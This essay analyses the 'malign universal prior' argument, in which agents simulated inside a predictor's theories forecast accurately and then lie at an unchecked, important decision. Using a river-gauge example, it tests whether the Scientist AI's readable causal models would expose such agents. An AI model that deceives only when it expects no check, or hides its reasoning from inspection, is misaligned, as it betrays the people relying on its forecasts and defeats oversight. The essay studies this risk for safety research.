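# Human-readable causal theories as a guard against agents hidden in world models

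## How a theory inside a predictor can contain an agent

Bayesian prediction combines the forecasts of many candidate theories, weighting each theory by how plausible it is given the data. A theory, or hypothesis, here means a complete account of how the data arise, one that assigns a probability to every possible next observation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and colleagues propose building advanced AI on this principle. Their design, the Scientist AI, would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own.

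The design must deal with a problem that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. Some theories describe worlds that contain reasoning beings, and in some of those theories the beings may control what the theory predicts. If the predictor gives such a theory enough weight, the predictor's forecasts start to serve goals that no designer chose. Bengio's group addresses this partly by restricting theories to networks of causes and effects among statements that people can read. Whether that restriction helps depends on how an agent gets into a theory.

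### Weighing theories

The predictor starts from a prior, which is a weight for each theory before any data arrive. After each observation it multiplies every weight by the probability that the theory gave to what happened (the likelihood), then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. A forecast is the average of the theories' predictions, with the posterior as the weights. If theory i has prior weight w(i) and gives probability μᵢ(x) to the whole record x so far, then

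posterior weight of i = w(i) μᵢ(x) / Σⱼ w(j) μⱼ(x).

A common prior favours short theories. It gives a theory that takes L bits to write in a fixed language the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. A theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight, but if it gives each observation twice the probability that the shorter one does, ten observations make the two weights equal.

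In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit by using a universal programming language, one that can express any computation. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula: the prior probability of a string x is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. A computer can approximate this "universal prior" more and more closely but cannot compute it exactly. The prior is appealing because it includes every computable pattern, which also makes it the natural place to look for hidden agents. It allows a program that simulates a planet full of people just as it allows one that prints 0101 forever.

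### Three theories of a river gauge

Suppose a town wants a forecast of tomorrow's reading on its river gauge. Under theory A, the only thing that affects the level is rain in the hills, which raises it a day later.

Theory B adds an upstream operator who wants to keep a mill's cellar dry and so opens a sluice gate whenever the river nears three metres. This is a theory about an agent, and it may well be true. If the river keeps stalling just under three metres after heavy rain, the posterior should move towards theory B, because it predicts the stall and theory A does not.

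Theory C is a program that simulates a reasoner somewhere else and uses the number that reasoner writes down as its forecast. The reasoner has worked out that someone will read the number and act on it. For years it writes what theory B would have predicted. Then, one night when the town has to decide whether to evacuate, the reasoner writes a low figure because an evacuation doesn't serve its goals.

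Only theory C is malign, in the sense that a simulated agent chooses the predictions for their effect on whoever uses them. The sluice operator's goal also affects the forecast, but only by changing the water level, which the forecast then follows. In theory C, the agent's goal affects the forecast directly, whatever the water does. Even if the sluice operator reads the town's forecast every morning and sets the gate by it, a theory that includes this habit is harmless, because its forecast still tracks the river. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for a predictor as a whole in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. An honest predictor can forecast other people's plans and deceptions, and even the effects of its own published answers, without choosing its answers for those effects. A guard that rejected every theory containing an agent would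 also reject those that include the sluice operator, and the town would get worse forecasts.

During the quiet years, theories B and C make the same predictions, so each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at its prior value. It therefore matters a great deal whether C could be as short as B. Intuitively it could not, since C looks like B with a schemer added.

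### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued otherwise in the 2016 essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?" Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), with worked numbers and a list of objections.

The universal prior counts the bits in a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. A program that simulates an entire universe from its first moment may therefore be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because a universe can have a simple beginning, while the Earth's present state is complex. Xu compares this with an invented programming language that requires every character to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write nearly anything in that language is to call a built-in command that runs ordinary code. If the tenfold typing made programs safer, the shortest programs would all bypass that protection.

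A short program for a universe can also give rise to agents that nobody wrote into it. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Xu roughly estimates that the rule takes 4 to 6 bytes, a starting pattern from which intelligent life eventually develops takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes 2. The total is about 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and nobody has produced a thinking being in the Game of Life. But the argument can tolerate a large error in the total, because Xu estimates that the observations surrounding an important decision contain a million bytes of information or more.

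The beings in such a universe might study their physics, find it simple, and conclude that their universe carries weight in the universal prior of people elsewhere. Those people would then be relying partly on what happens at the spot where the program reads its output. The beings cannot see which spot that is, but they can work out which spots are simplest to specify and arrange matter there to spell out a message. In comments under Cohen's critical essay *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano described this from the point of view of such a civilisation, which spends a small fraction of its resources on the project and writes to many possible output channels at once. The civilisation may act on the plan with a probability of only 1%, a penalty of about 7 bits.

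To gain influence, the beings first have to predict well, because a program that gets the river wrong loses weight with every reading. So they simulate other worlds, look for places where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision, and reproduce the data that the people there will have seen. They can ignore all other places. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to try to influence. If so, the civilisation can concentrate its predictions by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which gives it an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this advantage the anthropic update. An ordinary physical theory doesn't have it and must pick out this gauge, on this river, from everything else in the universe.

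Xu argues that the last step, the deviation, doesn't make the program longer. The program contains some physics and a starting state, and the beings work out for themselves the plan to behave well for a time and then deviate. This is Xu's reply to the objection that a program that predicts well and then switches to lying would seem to be longer than one that simply predicts well, and so to have less weight.

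The beings would also choose when to lie, since the next morning's reading would expose a false prediction about an ordinary day. Christiano later reduced the requirements to two. The predictor must get no feedback on some important decisions, and agents inside its theories must be able to recognise those decisions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case that nearly meets these requirements. People ask a predictor what someone will say after spending the next year thinking in a sealed room. Until the year ends and they learn the true answer, they have only the prediction, which could be a manipulative message that aliens composed to take over their systems.

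### What the bound on error covers

A weighted mixture of theories predicts almost as well as any theory in it, up to a fixed limit on the extra loss. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecast of 1/2 has a log loss of one bit and a forecast of 1/8 has a log loss of three. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves that on any sequence of data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any theory i in it by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the theory's prior weight. The mixture's probability for the whole record x is a sum that includes w(i)μᵢ(x), where μᵢ(x) is the probability theory i gives to that record. The sum is therefore at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms gives the bound. With a prior of 2^(−L), the bound is L bits. If theory B takes 500 bits to write, the mixture's total loss will never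 exceed theory B's by more than 500 bits, however long the record grows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that, given enough observations from a computable source, the universal mixture predicts future observations accurately.

So no malign theory can often mislead people about things they check. But log loss measures surprise rather than harm, so a limit on it does not rule out a single ruinous forecast. Say that theory C is ten bits shorter than theory B and that the two have predicted the river equally well so far. Theory C then has about 99.9% of the weight between them and theory B about 0.1%. On the night of the storm, theory B gives a flood a 99.9% chance and theory C gives it 0.1%. The mixture forecasts a 0.2% chance, the residents stay in bed, and the river floods. The mixture's log loss on that forecast is about nine bits. B and C now have equal weight, and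 the theorem limits all further excess loss relative to theory B to one bit. The guarantee still holds, because before the storm it allowed ten bits of excess loss and this forecast used about nine of them.

If nobody records the outcome, even this correction doesn't happen. If the town asks how high the river would have risen with a dam open that was in fact kept shut, no reading will ever contradict theory C's answer, so the theory keeps its weight and its simulated reasoner can lie again. More data doesn't fix this, because data from ordinary days trains the mixture only on ordinary days, when the simulated reasoner has every reason to be accurate.

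The guarantee of eventual accuracy also assumes that the source is computable, and a world that reacts to the predictor may not be. Sterkenburg retells an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A mixture that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot itself be computable. So a river whose keepers set its gates by the mixture's forecasts can fall outside the class of worlds for which the theorem guarantees accuracy.

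### Doubts and replies

Researchers dispute how much weight malign theories would have. Cole Wyeth used to hold that there was no attack, because if the universal prior gives serious weight to a simulation whose owners might interfere, then perhaps that is the correct conclusion and people should worry about it too. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly gave up this view after talking with Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and above all Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth's reason is that Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that something has to be computing it. People know that their predictor sits in a machine somebody built for a purpose, but under the universal prior the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. A theory in which simulators care only about decision-makers therefore gains an unearned advantage, because it needs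 very little extra information to pick out the robot and its camera.

Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, because the simulating universe has to meet many conditions. It needs simple physics and enough computing power for simulation on a vast scale, and its inhabitants have to care a good deal about universes they can never visit. Intelligent life also has to evolve fairly early because, as Demski noticed, specifying a very late date may take many bits. Wyeth estimates that even a universe that met every condition would not start far ahead of the ordinary theories, and it would lose weight as time passed without interference.

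Kosoy traces part of the problem to the way theories locate the observer. To predict a gauge reading, a theory needs not only physics but also what Kosoy, in a review of Xu's essay, calls a bridge rule, which states where in the physical world to find the data that the predictor receives. This rule is long for the river theory, but simulators can put the data somewhere that is simple to specify, so the malign theory needs only a shorter rule. Kosoy calls predictors "cartesian" if their theories refer directly to their own observations, and expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful cartesian predictor, including neural networks and predictors that penalise long running times. Kosoy's proposed cure is to have theories describe a world that already contains the predictor, so that they need no bridge rule.

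Christiano accepted that this would remove one advantage of malign theories but doubted that it would solve the problem. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason for doubt. Aliens could build many real predictors on real planets and feed them all the same data. A predictor that reasoned correctly about which predictor it was likely to be would then conclude that it was probably one of theirs. A partial solution might still be useful, because a cautious system can decline to answer when its leading theories disagree. This works only if the true theory stays among the leading theories, and Christiano put the limit at about 30 bits behind the malign ones, or a ratio of about a billion to one.

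Cohen questions whether the beings inside a program could control its output, since they get no evidence of how the program produces it. With 80 output instructions and three possibilities for each, they face 3^80 cases and can't tell which is theirs, so putting a beacon in a special-looking place is only a guess. Christiano replies in the same exchange that they don't need to find the right channel, only to cover a larger share of the possible channels than the ordinary theory does, and that a rule that happens to read out one camera on one planet is already extraordinarily rare. Christiano's argument seems the better of the two, but it depends on counts of bits that nobody has carried out.

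Others have asked whether the universal prior is the right setting for the argument. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that beings inside a computable program cannot run an uncomputable prior or simulate anyone who does. A reply grants that a malign theory must use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor around it, and adds that such differences are common because almost any problem has fast and slow solutions. Matolcsi (2024) holds in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior matters little to the argument and that a more general argument can replace it.

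In the 2016 essay, Christiano estimated that simulated agents are probably the largest component of the universal prior wherever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. In a later exchange, Christiano agreed that this was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. On that later view, trouble comes when the agents inside a predictor's theories are far more capable than the predictor, a situation designers have other reasons to avoid. However, Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks' implicit tendency to favor some solutions over others, and neural networks are widely used.

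### The proposed remedy

The original argument assumes a language in which a theory can be any program. A few lines of code can then specify a universe, and nobody reading them would see the agents in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites Christiano's worry by name and proposes a different language. Its world model is a collection of variables, each with only a few direct causes and each named by a true-or-false statement in natural language, mathematics or code. Theory B fits this form easily because "the operator opened the gate" is a statement, and its causes are the river's level and the operator's wish to keep a cellar dry. Theory C would have to present its reasoner in the same way, with statements about what the reasoner knows and wants and an arrow from those wants to the forecast. The hope is that either such a theory becomes too long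 to carry much weight or anyone who reads it can see its agent.

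## What the Scientist AI design makes readable and what it leaves unreadable

A theory is readable if a person can state what each of its variables means and how each variable depends on its causes. The Scientist AI design conveys each variable's meaning by using a sentence as its name. But the rule that computes a variable from its causes can be either a line of English or a computer program of any length. Theory C, in which a simulated reasoner writes the river forecasts, is a computer program, so the design does not exclude it.

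Two papers describe the design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sketched it without equations in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues gave formal definitions in July 2026.

### The 2025 version

In 2025 the design consisted of two neural networks. The world model generates theories to explain the data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

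The theories are causal models. Each is a graph that links statements to their direct causes, with a rule for each statement, called its mechanism, that computes from those causes whether the statement is true. The world model should produce theories in proportion to their posterior weights. To train it, the 2025 paper suggests generative flow networks, a method for teaching a neural network to sample objects in proportion to a score. Researchers had already used this method to generate causal models from data, but only for narrow subjects with short theories. Nobody had shown that it would work at the scale of the largest AI systems.

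The inference machine is separate because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The nine rules of Go fit on one page of code, but no computer can calculate perfect play from them, and strong play takes a large neural network. The same is true of everyday questions. A causal model may state directly how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains. But working out how likely it is that it rained if the grass is wet requires adding up all the other ways the grass could have got wet, including causes that aren't in the question, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes, so the inference machine learns to estimate the total instead. Much of its training data would be synthetic examples generated from the world model's theories.

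In this version, people could read the theories but not the calculation that turns them into an answer. The 2025 paper concedes that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". It compares the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

The inference machine also affects how much weight each theory gets. The weight depends on the probability that the theory assigns to the data, and for large theories the system may have to use the inference machine's estimate of that probability. If a theory takes too much computation to use, the estimate tends to be too low and the theory loses weight. The system would therefore rely on chemistry to predict the behaviour of large molecules, even though quantum physics is more accurate in principle.

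### Statements, causes and mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues build the formal version out of statements, each of which must describe a definite property of the world. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" does not qualify, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. Each statement has a statement-variable, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. A quantity such as the height of a river needs many variables, for example one for "the level is above 2.9 metres" and another for "the level is above 3 metres".

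A causal model, written W, supplies three things for each variable v:

- a finite set of other variables, pa(v), which are its direct causes or "parents"
- a finite set of noise variables, η(v), which act like independent coin tosses
- a mechanism f, which takes the values of the parents and the noise and returns the value of v, so that v = f(pa(v), η(v)).

Theory B, the one with the sluice operator, might contain the following mechanism. Let R stand for "heavy rain fell in the hills yesterday", G for "the operator opened the gate last night" and H for "the gauge reads above three metres this morning". The parents of H are R, G and three noise variables, each a fair coin flip. H is true if and only if R is true and G is false, except that the result flips when all three coins come up heads, which happens one time in eight. After heavy rain, the gauge reads above three metres with probability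 7/8 if the gate stayed shut and 1/8 if the operator opened it.

Anyone can follow this rule. Written as a table, it has 32 rows, one for each combination of two causes and three coins. A mechanism with 20 inputs would need more than a million rows. In the 2025 paper, each statement was meant to have few direct causes, but the 2026 definition allows any finite number.

There are far too many statements to list a mechanism for each, so Bengio and colleagues treat W as a computer program that takes a variable's name and returns its mechanism. The prior gives some weight to every W and, in the version they suggest, favours short programs.

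Even a person who could read W would have to interpret it with care. Two different programs can describe the same causal model, and it can be hard to tell when they do. Models with different arrows can also be impossible to tell apart. For example, one W may have an object's mass in kilograms causing its mass in pounds, while another reverses the arrow.

The variables include the system's own released answers, because an answer can change what people do. No causal model may treat a released answer as a direct or indirect cause of the data the system learned from. This rule prevents a loop between answers and training data, but it does not exclude theory C, in which the reasoner works out in advance how people will use the answer and needs no signal from it.

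### Programs of any length

A Bayesian system can settle on the correct theory only if that theory is among its candidates. Bengio and colleagues require at least one candidate theory W to be correct, meaning that assuming W yields the true probabilities. They support this by pointing out that theories are written in a general language, which includes "natural language, mathematics, and computer code of unrestricted length". They also rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following explicit steps. Every known scientific model would therefore fit into the language.

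So would theory C. A program W could receive the sentence "the gauge reads above three metres this morning", simulate theory C's universe, pass the sentence to the reasoner inside and wait for a 0 or a 1. It could then return a mechanism with no parents and no noise that always gives that value. This satisfies the definition of a causal model. Every variable still has a plain English name, and if W treats them all this way, the graph has no arrows. Someone inspecting the graph would find no agent, because the reasoner is in the code that produces the mechanisms. The definition alone does not require theory C to describe its reasoner in statements.

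The prior penalises long programs, and the 2025 paper argues that it would therefore penalise a theory with an agent's goals written into it. But a short program can still be hard to understand. For example, the Game of Life has a short rule, but you can't tell from reading it which patterns will appear on the grid.

The 2025 paper had already allowed another kind of unreadable mechanism. A theory may specify the parameters of a machine-learning predictor (the numbers that determine how a trained neural network behaves) that predicts a particular variable in a particular kind of situation. The paper calls this "a solution of last resort" because such a theory would be long, and the world model would rank a more compact theory above it if both explained the data equally well.

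Here the preference for short theories protects readability only until enough data arrive. Suppose a small network for predicting the river has 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each. A theory that includes it starts about 16,000 bits behind one without it. If the network improves the prediction of each gauge reading by a tenth of a bit on average, the longer theory catches up after 160,000 readings, which a gauge reporting every 15 minutes produces in less than five years. After that, the posterior favours the theory with the network, unless some short rule predicts as well. People could still read the network's inputs and outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other.

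### Keeping claims apart from facts

People wrote most of the text that AI systems learn from, and people lie and make mistakes. A language model learns to predict how such text continues. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, not whether a statement is true. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build the Scientist AI.

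The Scientist AI would learn from two kinds of record, factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven result. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the place and date. Contextualization, the process that turns raw text into these records, treats nearly everything as a communication act by default. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, Bengio puts even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

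Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose list of frequently asked questions states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The system would store the fact that the society stated this in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is, rather than storing the claim as a fact about the Earth. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine someone flooding the internet with text that says the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, but the system, trained on contextualized data, would mainly learn about the people who make it.

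The claim becomes a latent variable, which the system must infer because it does not observe its value. Whenever a query involves a record that someone asserted X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, which can also include others, such as the writer's intentions. Bengio and colleagues need this rule because direct factual observations are scarce outside mathematics and the formal sciences. Without it, the system would get little training in judging what is true in most subjects, and might predict what people would say instead. The scheme also assumes that the words in a latent statement keep their ordinary meaning, and Bengio said in the talk that drift in meaning could not be completely ruled out.

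Separating claims from facts guards against one way a predictor can acquire goals, which is by imitating writers who have them. It doesn't guard against theory C, because a simulated reasoner can reproduce measurements and attributed quotations equally well while it waits for a question whose answer nobody will check.

### One query from question to probability

Suppose heavy rain fell in the hills yesterday, and this morning people in the town want to know whether the river is above three metres. Nobody has read the gauge yet. The mill owner has told the local newspaper that the gate stayed shut last night.

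The system records the rainfall as a factual observation and the owner's remark as a communication act, with the newspaper's name and the date attached. A person can read both records and compare them with the rain gauge and the newspaper. Nobody can inspect the procedure that sorts raw text into these two kinds, because the 2026 paper specifies what it must achieve but gives no algorithm.

The query is a pair (x, y), and both parts are readable: x is the context, here the two records, and y is the statement "the gauge reads above three metres this morning". The query goes to a neural network called the Predictor, or Q, which replaces the inference machine. Its output, Q(y | x), estimates the posterior probability that y is true given x.

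The Predictor can answer directly, which Bengio and colleagues call "system 1" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. If it returns 0.6, for example, the town can read the question and the number but no steps in between.

In the slower "system 2", a trained model called the Explainer first proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the question, and sometimes a graph of how they are connected. It must include "the gate stayed shut last night", because the owner claimed it. It might add "the owner wants to hide that the operator used the gate", which nobody can observe directly. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities.

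To keep the arithmetic short, take only the statement about the gate. Say the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.4, in view of the rain and the owner's remark. The Predictor also estimates that the river is above three metres with probability 7/8 if the statement is true and 1/8 if it is false. The answer is then

0.4 × 7/8 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.425.

With more statements, there are soon too many combinations of truth values to add up, so the system samples several using the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results.

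A person can read the statement about the gate, the three probabilities and the sum. This is much more useful than the 0.6 alone, because the town can send someone to look at the gate. But the network's calculation of the 0.4 is as unreadable as the calculation behind its direct answer, and so is the Explainer's process for picking this statement over others. If the town asks why the probability is 0.4, it gets more statements and probabilities from the same network.

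The answer reaches the town only if ordinary computer code, called the scaffold, releases it. The Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified, and the scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. A person can audit the code and the threshold, but the risk estimates are again outputs of the network.

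The system never writes out a theory W during this process. The posterior over causal models defines the number that the Predictor should output, and the Explainer offers a few statements that bear on one question. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents". They expect that if such a model came to dominate, people could detect it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. That would work if the explanation mentioned the agent. But if W keeps its reasoner in code, no statement about the reasoner is among the causes of the forecast, so an explanation that followed W's graph would not mention the reasoner.

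### From the 2025 plan to the 2026 requirements

In the 2025 plan, a network would write out pieces of causal models that people could inspect. The 2026 design trains the Predictor to approach the posterior and has the Explainer propose statements when queries require them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the causal world model as implicit in the Predictor (which they call the estimator) until the Explainer (the generator) draws out the relevant parts. They also write that predictions must flow through a readable causal structure, but the formal definitions do not require this of every answer, since they allow the Predictor to respond directly.

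The argument for safety has also changed. The 2025 paper predicts that theories will be readable because the system will favor those that are short and easy to calculate with, as human scientists do. The 2026 paper keeps the preference for short theories, but its main case for safety is a theorem about how rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor, with readable explanations as additional support.

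Neither paper limits how long a theory can be. According to the 2025 version, the prior will weed out most long, unreadable theories. The 2026 version needs an unrestricted language because its argument for accuracy assumes that a correct W exists. The obvious fix, banning general-purpose code to keep out theory C, might therefore also exclude the correct theory.

The 2026 paper sets out requirements for a Scientist AI but does not present a finished system. It requires a training objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, but does not fully explain how to construct one. It also specifies that the Predictor should not start as an existing language model, which rules out the quickest way to build it. Researchers could still convert a language model to test whether the approach makes a system safer or more accurate.

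LawZero has not published an implementation since. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the formal paper, mentions experiments the team proposes to run. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a press article from November 10, 2026, described the AI as still being built. In late November, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 paper, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. None of these contains a causal model or an explanation produced by a working Scientist AI.

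## Which limits on a causal language exclude a planner

The phrase "causal graph" covers languages that differ widely in what they can compute. The Scientist AI's language allows code of any length, so it admits theory C, but a stricter one might not. Whether a language admits theory C depends on whether it can express planning, because the reasoner in theory C has to work out what the town would do after each forecast it might receive.

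Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the usual definition from economics. An agent has a world-model, which gives the probability of each course of events τ under each policy π, and a utility function u, which scores courses of events. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax over π of E[u(τ)].

A planner here is any computation that follows this rule, even if it has only two options and looks one step ahead. The sluice operator in theory B may also be a planner, so a language that excludes planners could be unable to express theory B as well as theory C.

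### Two versions of the sluice gate

Two theories of how the operator sets the gate both use the statements R, "heavy rain is falling in the hills", and G, "the operator opens the gate".

In version one, R is the only cause of G, and the mechanism is a table with two rows: open the gate if it rains, and keep it closed if it doesn't.

Version two adds two statements about what the operator expects. F₀ is "the operator expects a flood if the gate stays closed", and F₁ is "the operator expects a flood if the gate is open". The operator believes that the river floods if and only if it rains and the gate is closed. Putting "closed" into that rule makes F₀ true exactly when R is true, and putting in "open" makes F₁ always false. The operator picks the setting with no expected flood and keeps the gate closed on a tie, so G is true if and only if F₀ is true and F₁ is false.

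| Rain | Flood expected if closed (F₀) | Flood expected if open (F₁) | Version two | Version one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No (a tie) | Closed | Closed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Open | Open |

The two versions always set the gate the same way, so records of rain and gate settings can't distinguish them, but an experiment that changed the operator's beliefs could.

Only version two plans. Its world-model is the flood rule, its utility is 1 if there is no flood and 0 if there is, and G selects the setting with the higher utility. Version one has no model of what the gate does. It resembles Levine's example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which turns up the cooling as the room gets colder.

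A person can read every statement in version two and every row of its tables. No single mechanism plans, since F₀ and F₁ each apply one rule to the weather and G compares two truth values. The planning comes from how they connect. Making each node readable therefore does not limit what the whole graph computes. Any such limit has to come from the form of the mechanisms, the number of variables or the number of steps between input and output.

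### Linear mechanisms

The most restrictive language has a fixed list of variables and allows only linear mechanisms, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a constant and some noise. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a linear graph computes only linear functions of its inputs, however many variables it has.

Such a graph cannot pick the better of two options, because the larger of two scores is not a linear function of them. If both scores start at zero, raising either one to 1 raises the larger score by 1. In a linear function, raising both would then add 2, but the larger of 1 and 1 is only 1. The same argument rules out "and" and "or", so a linear theory C could not identify the fateful night from the combination of a storm, a town about to decide on an evacuation, and nobody to check the answer.

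Linear graphs can still do one kind of planning. Suppose the river will reach r metres if the gate stays closed, and opening the gate lowers it by a metres. The operator wants a level near 3 metres but also wants to save water for the mill, so minimises (r − 3 − a)² + a². The best choice is a = (r − 3)/2, which is linear in r. A linear graph can even search for this answer step by step. Starting from a = 0, each new variable is half the previous value plus (r − 3)/4. If r is 3.4 metres, the values are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, approaching the optimum of 0.2. Each step is a weighted sum that brings (r − 3 − a)² + a² closer to its minimum.

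This works because the cost is a sum of squares and the setting can take any value. When r is below 3 metres, the formula gives a negative opening, and a linear graph cannot express the rule that a gate's opening cannot go below zero.

A purely linear language also excludes every threshold and every case where the effect of one cause depends on another. It therefore cannot express "the river floods if it rains and the gate is closed", the fact on which the flood example depends.

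### Small graphs with small tables

A less restrictive language allows any mechanism that fits in a small table but limits the size of the graph. A graph of 20 true-or-false variables with at most two causes each has no more than 80 table rows, so a person could check every row in an afternoon.

Version two has four variables, each with at most two causes, so it fits easily. A size limit would exclude it only by allowing at most three variables or only one cause per variable. With one cause and no noise, a variable can only copy its cause, reverse it or ignore it. The one-cause limit therefore excludes the planner, but it also excludes the flood rule again.

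Limits on size restrict how far ahead a planner can look, but less than one might expect. Suppose the operator has a ten-day rain forecast and wants to avoid both flood and drought. There are 1,024 possible schedules for opening and closing the gate, and a graph with a separate variable for each would be large. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the last day, needs far fewer variables. If the river can be low, middle or high, the graph has one statement for each day and level, such as "from a high level on Thursday, the operator can still avoid trouble". This statement is true if some gate setting leads to a Friday level from which the operator can still avoid trouble. Its causes are Thursday's rain and the three statements for Friday, so its table has 16 rows.

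Thirty of these statements cover ten days. Adding ten for the rain and a few to record today's level and choose today's setting gives a planner with fewer than 50 variables and roughly 500 rows. Tightening a limit on size therefore removes factual knowledge long before it removes short-term planning. For example, a language limited to 100 variables would allow this planner but could not record whether it rained yesterday in each of 200 towns.

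### Graphs as circuits

Without a limit on the number of variables, causal graphs become as powerful as the circuits in a computer chip. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Complexity Theory*, define a Boolean circuit as a directed acyclic graph (one where no path of arrows leads back to its starting point) whose nodes are either inputs or gates that compute AND, OR or NOT. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, observe that every such circuit is a causal model in which each gate is a variable and the gate's inputs are its causes. They also argue that every acyclic causal model with true-or-false variables is equivalent to a circuit.

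The gates can look like ordinary cause and effect rather than electronics. *Linearity Properties of Bayes Nets with Binary Variables* (2013) describes networks in which some causes generate an effect and others prevent it. These networks are used in electrical engineering and as models of how people judge causes. Each cause works only with some probability, but if every cause always worked, an effect would occur when at least one generating cause was present and no preventing cause was.

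Two generating causes form an OR gate. An effect that occurs by default, with a single preventing cause, forms a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any circuit, because "A and B" means "not (not A or not B)". Version two of the sluice gate uses only generating and preventing causes. Rain causes a flood and an open gate prevents it. Expecting a flood with the gate closed causes the operator to open it, and expecting a flood with the gate open prevents the operator from opening it. So a language made only of "causes" and "prevents", which is about as readable as a causal language can be, can express planners.

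It also contains everything else that a fixed number of true-or-false inputs can determine. *Lecture 2* (Rao, 2024) proves that every function of n such inputs has a circuit that computes it. Setting the last input to 0 and then to 1 gives two functions of n − 1 inputs. The proof builds a circuit for each and uses the last input to select between their outputs. The selection takes only four gates, so each added input roughly doubles the size of the circuit. For 20 inputs, the construction needs at most about 2.6 million gates.

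A program that runs for T steps can be unrolled into a circuit of at most about T² gates, because the circuit can hold one copy of the program's memory for each step. Many planners finish within a known time, so they can be written as causal graphs of moderate size in which each node is a simple gate.

### Sparsity, acyclicity and depth

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the prior favours sparse theories, which consist of many specialised mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible. But sparsity alone excludes nothing, because Chockler and colleagues' circuits need at most two inputs per gate. A chain of smaller mechanisms can always replace one that has 20 causes, though the chain needs extra intermediate statements.

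A preference for small mechanisms may even favour planners. The ten-day gate planner has about 500 rows, whereas a single table listing the right setting for every combination of ten days' rain and three river levels has 3,072. For 20 days, the planner has about 1,000 rows and the table has more than three million. A rule that doesn't plan might also be short, but a preference for small mechanisms is no reason to expect one.

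Acyclicity, the ban on loops, excludes very little. The gate and the river can still affect each other if each statement is dated: the gate's position on Monday affects the river's level on Tuesday, which affects the gate's position on Tuesday. The ban does exclude mutual dependence at a single moment, such as a market price that supply and demand determine together.

Bengio and colleagues add that, in practice, no cause may be dated later than its effect. This rule doesn't exclude a planner, because when a planner acts today on account of what might happen on Friday, the cause is the expectation about Friday that it already has today.

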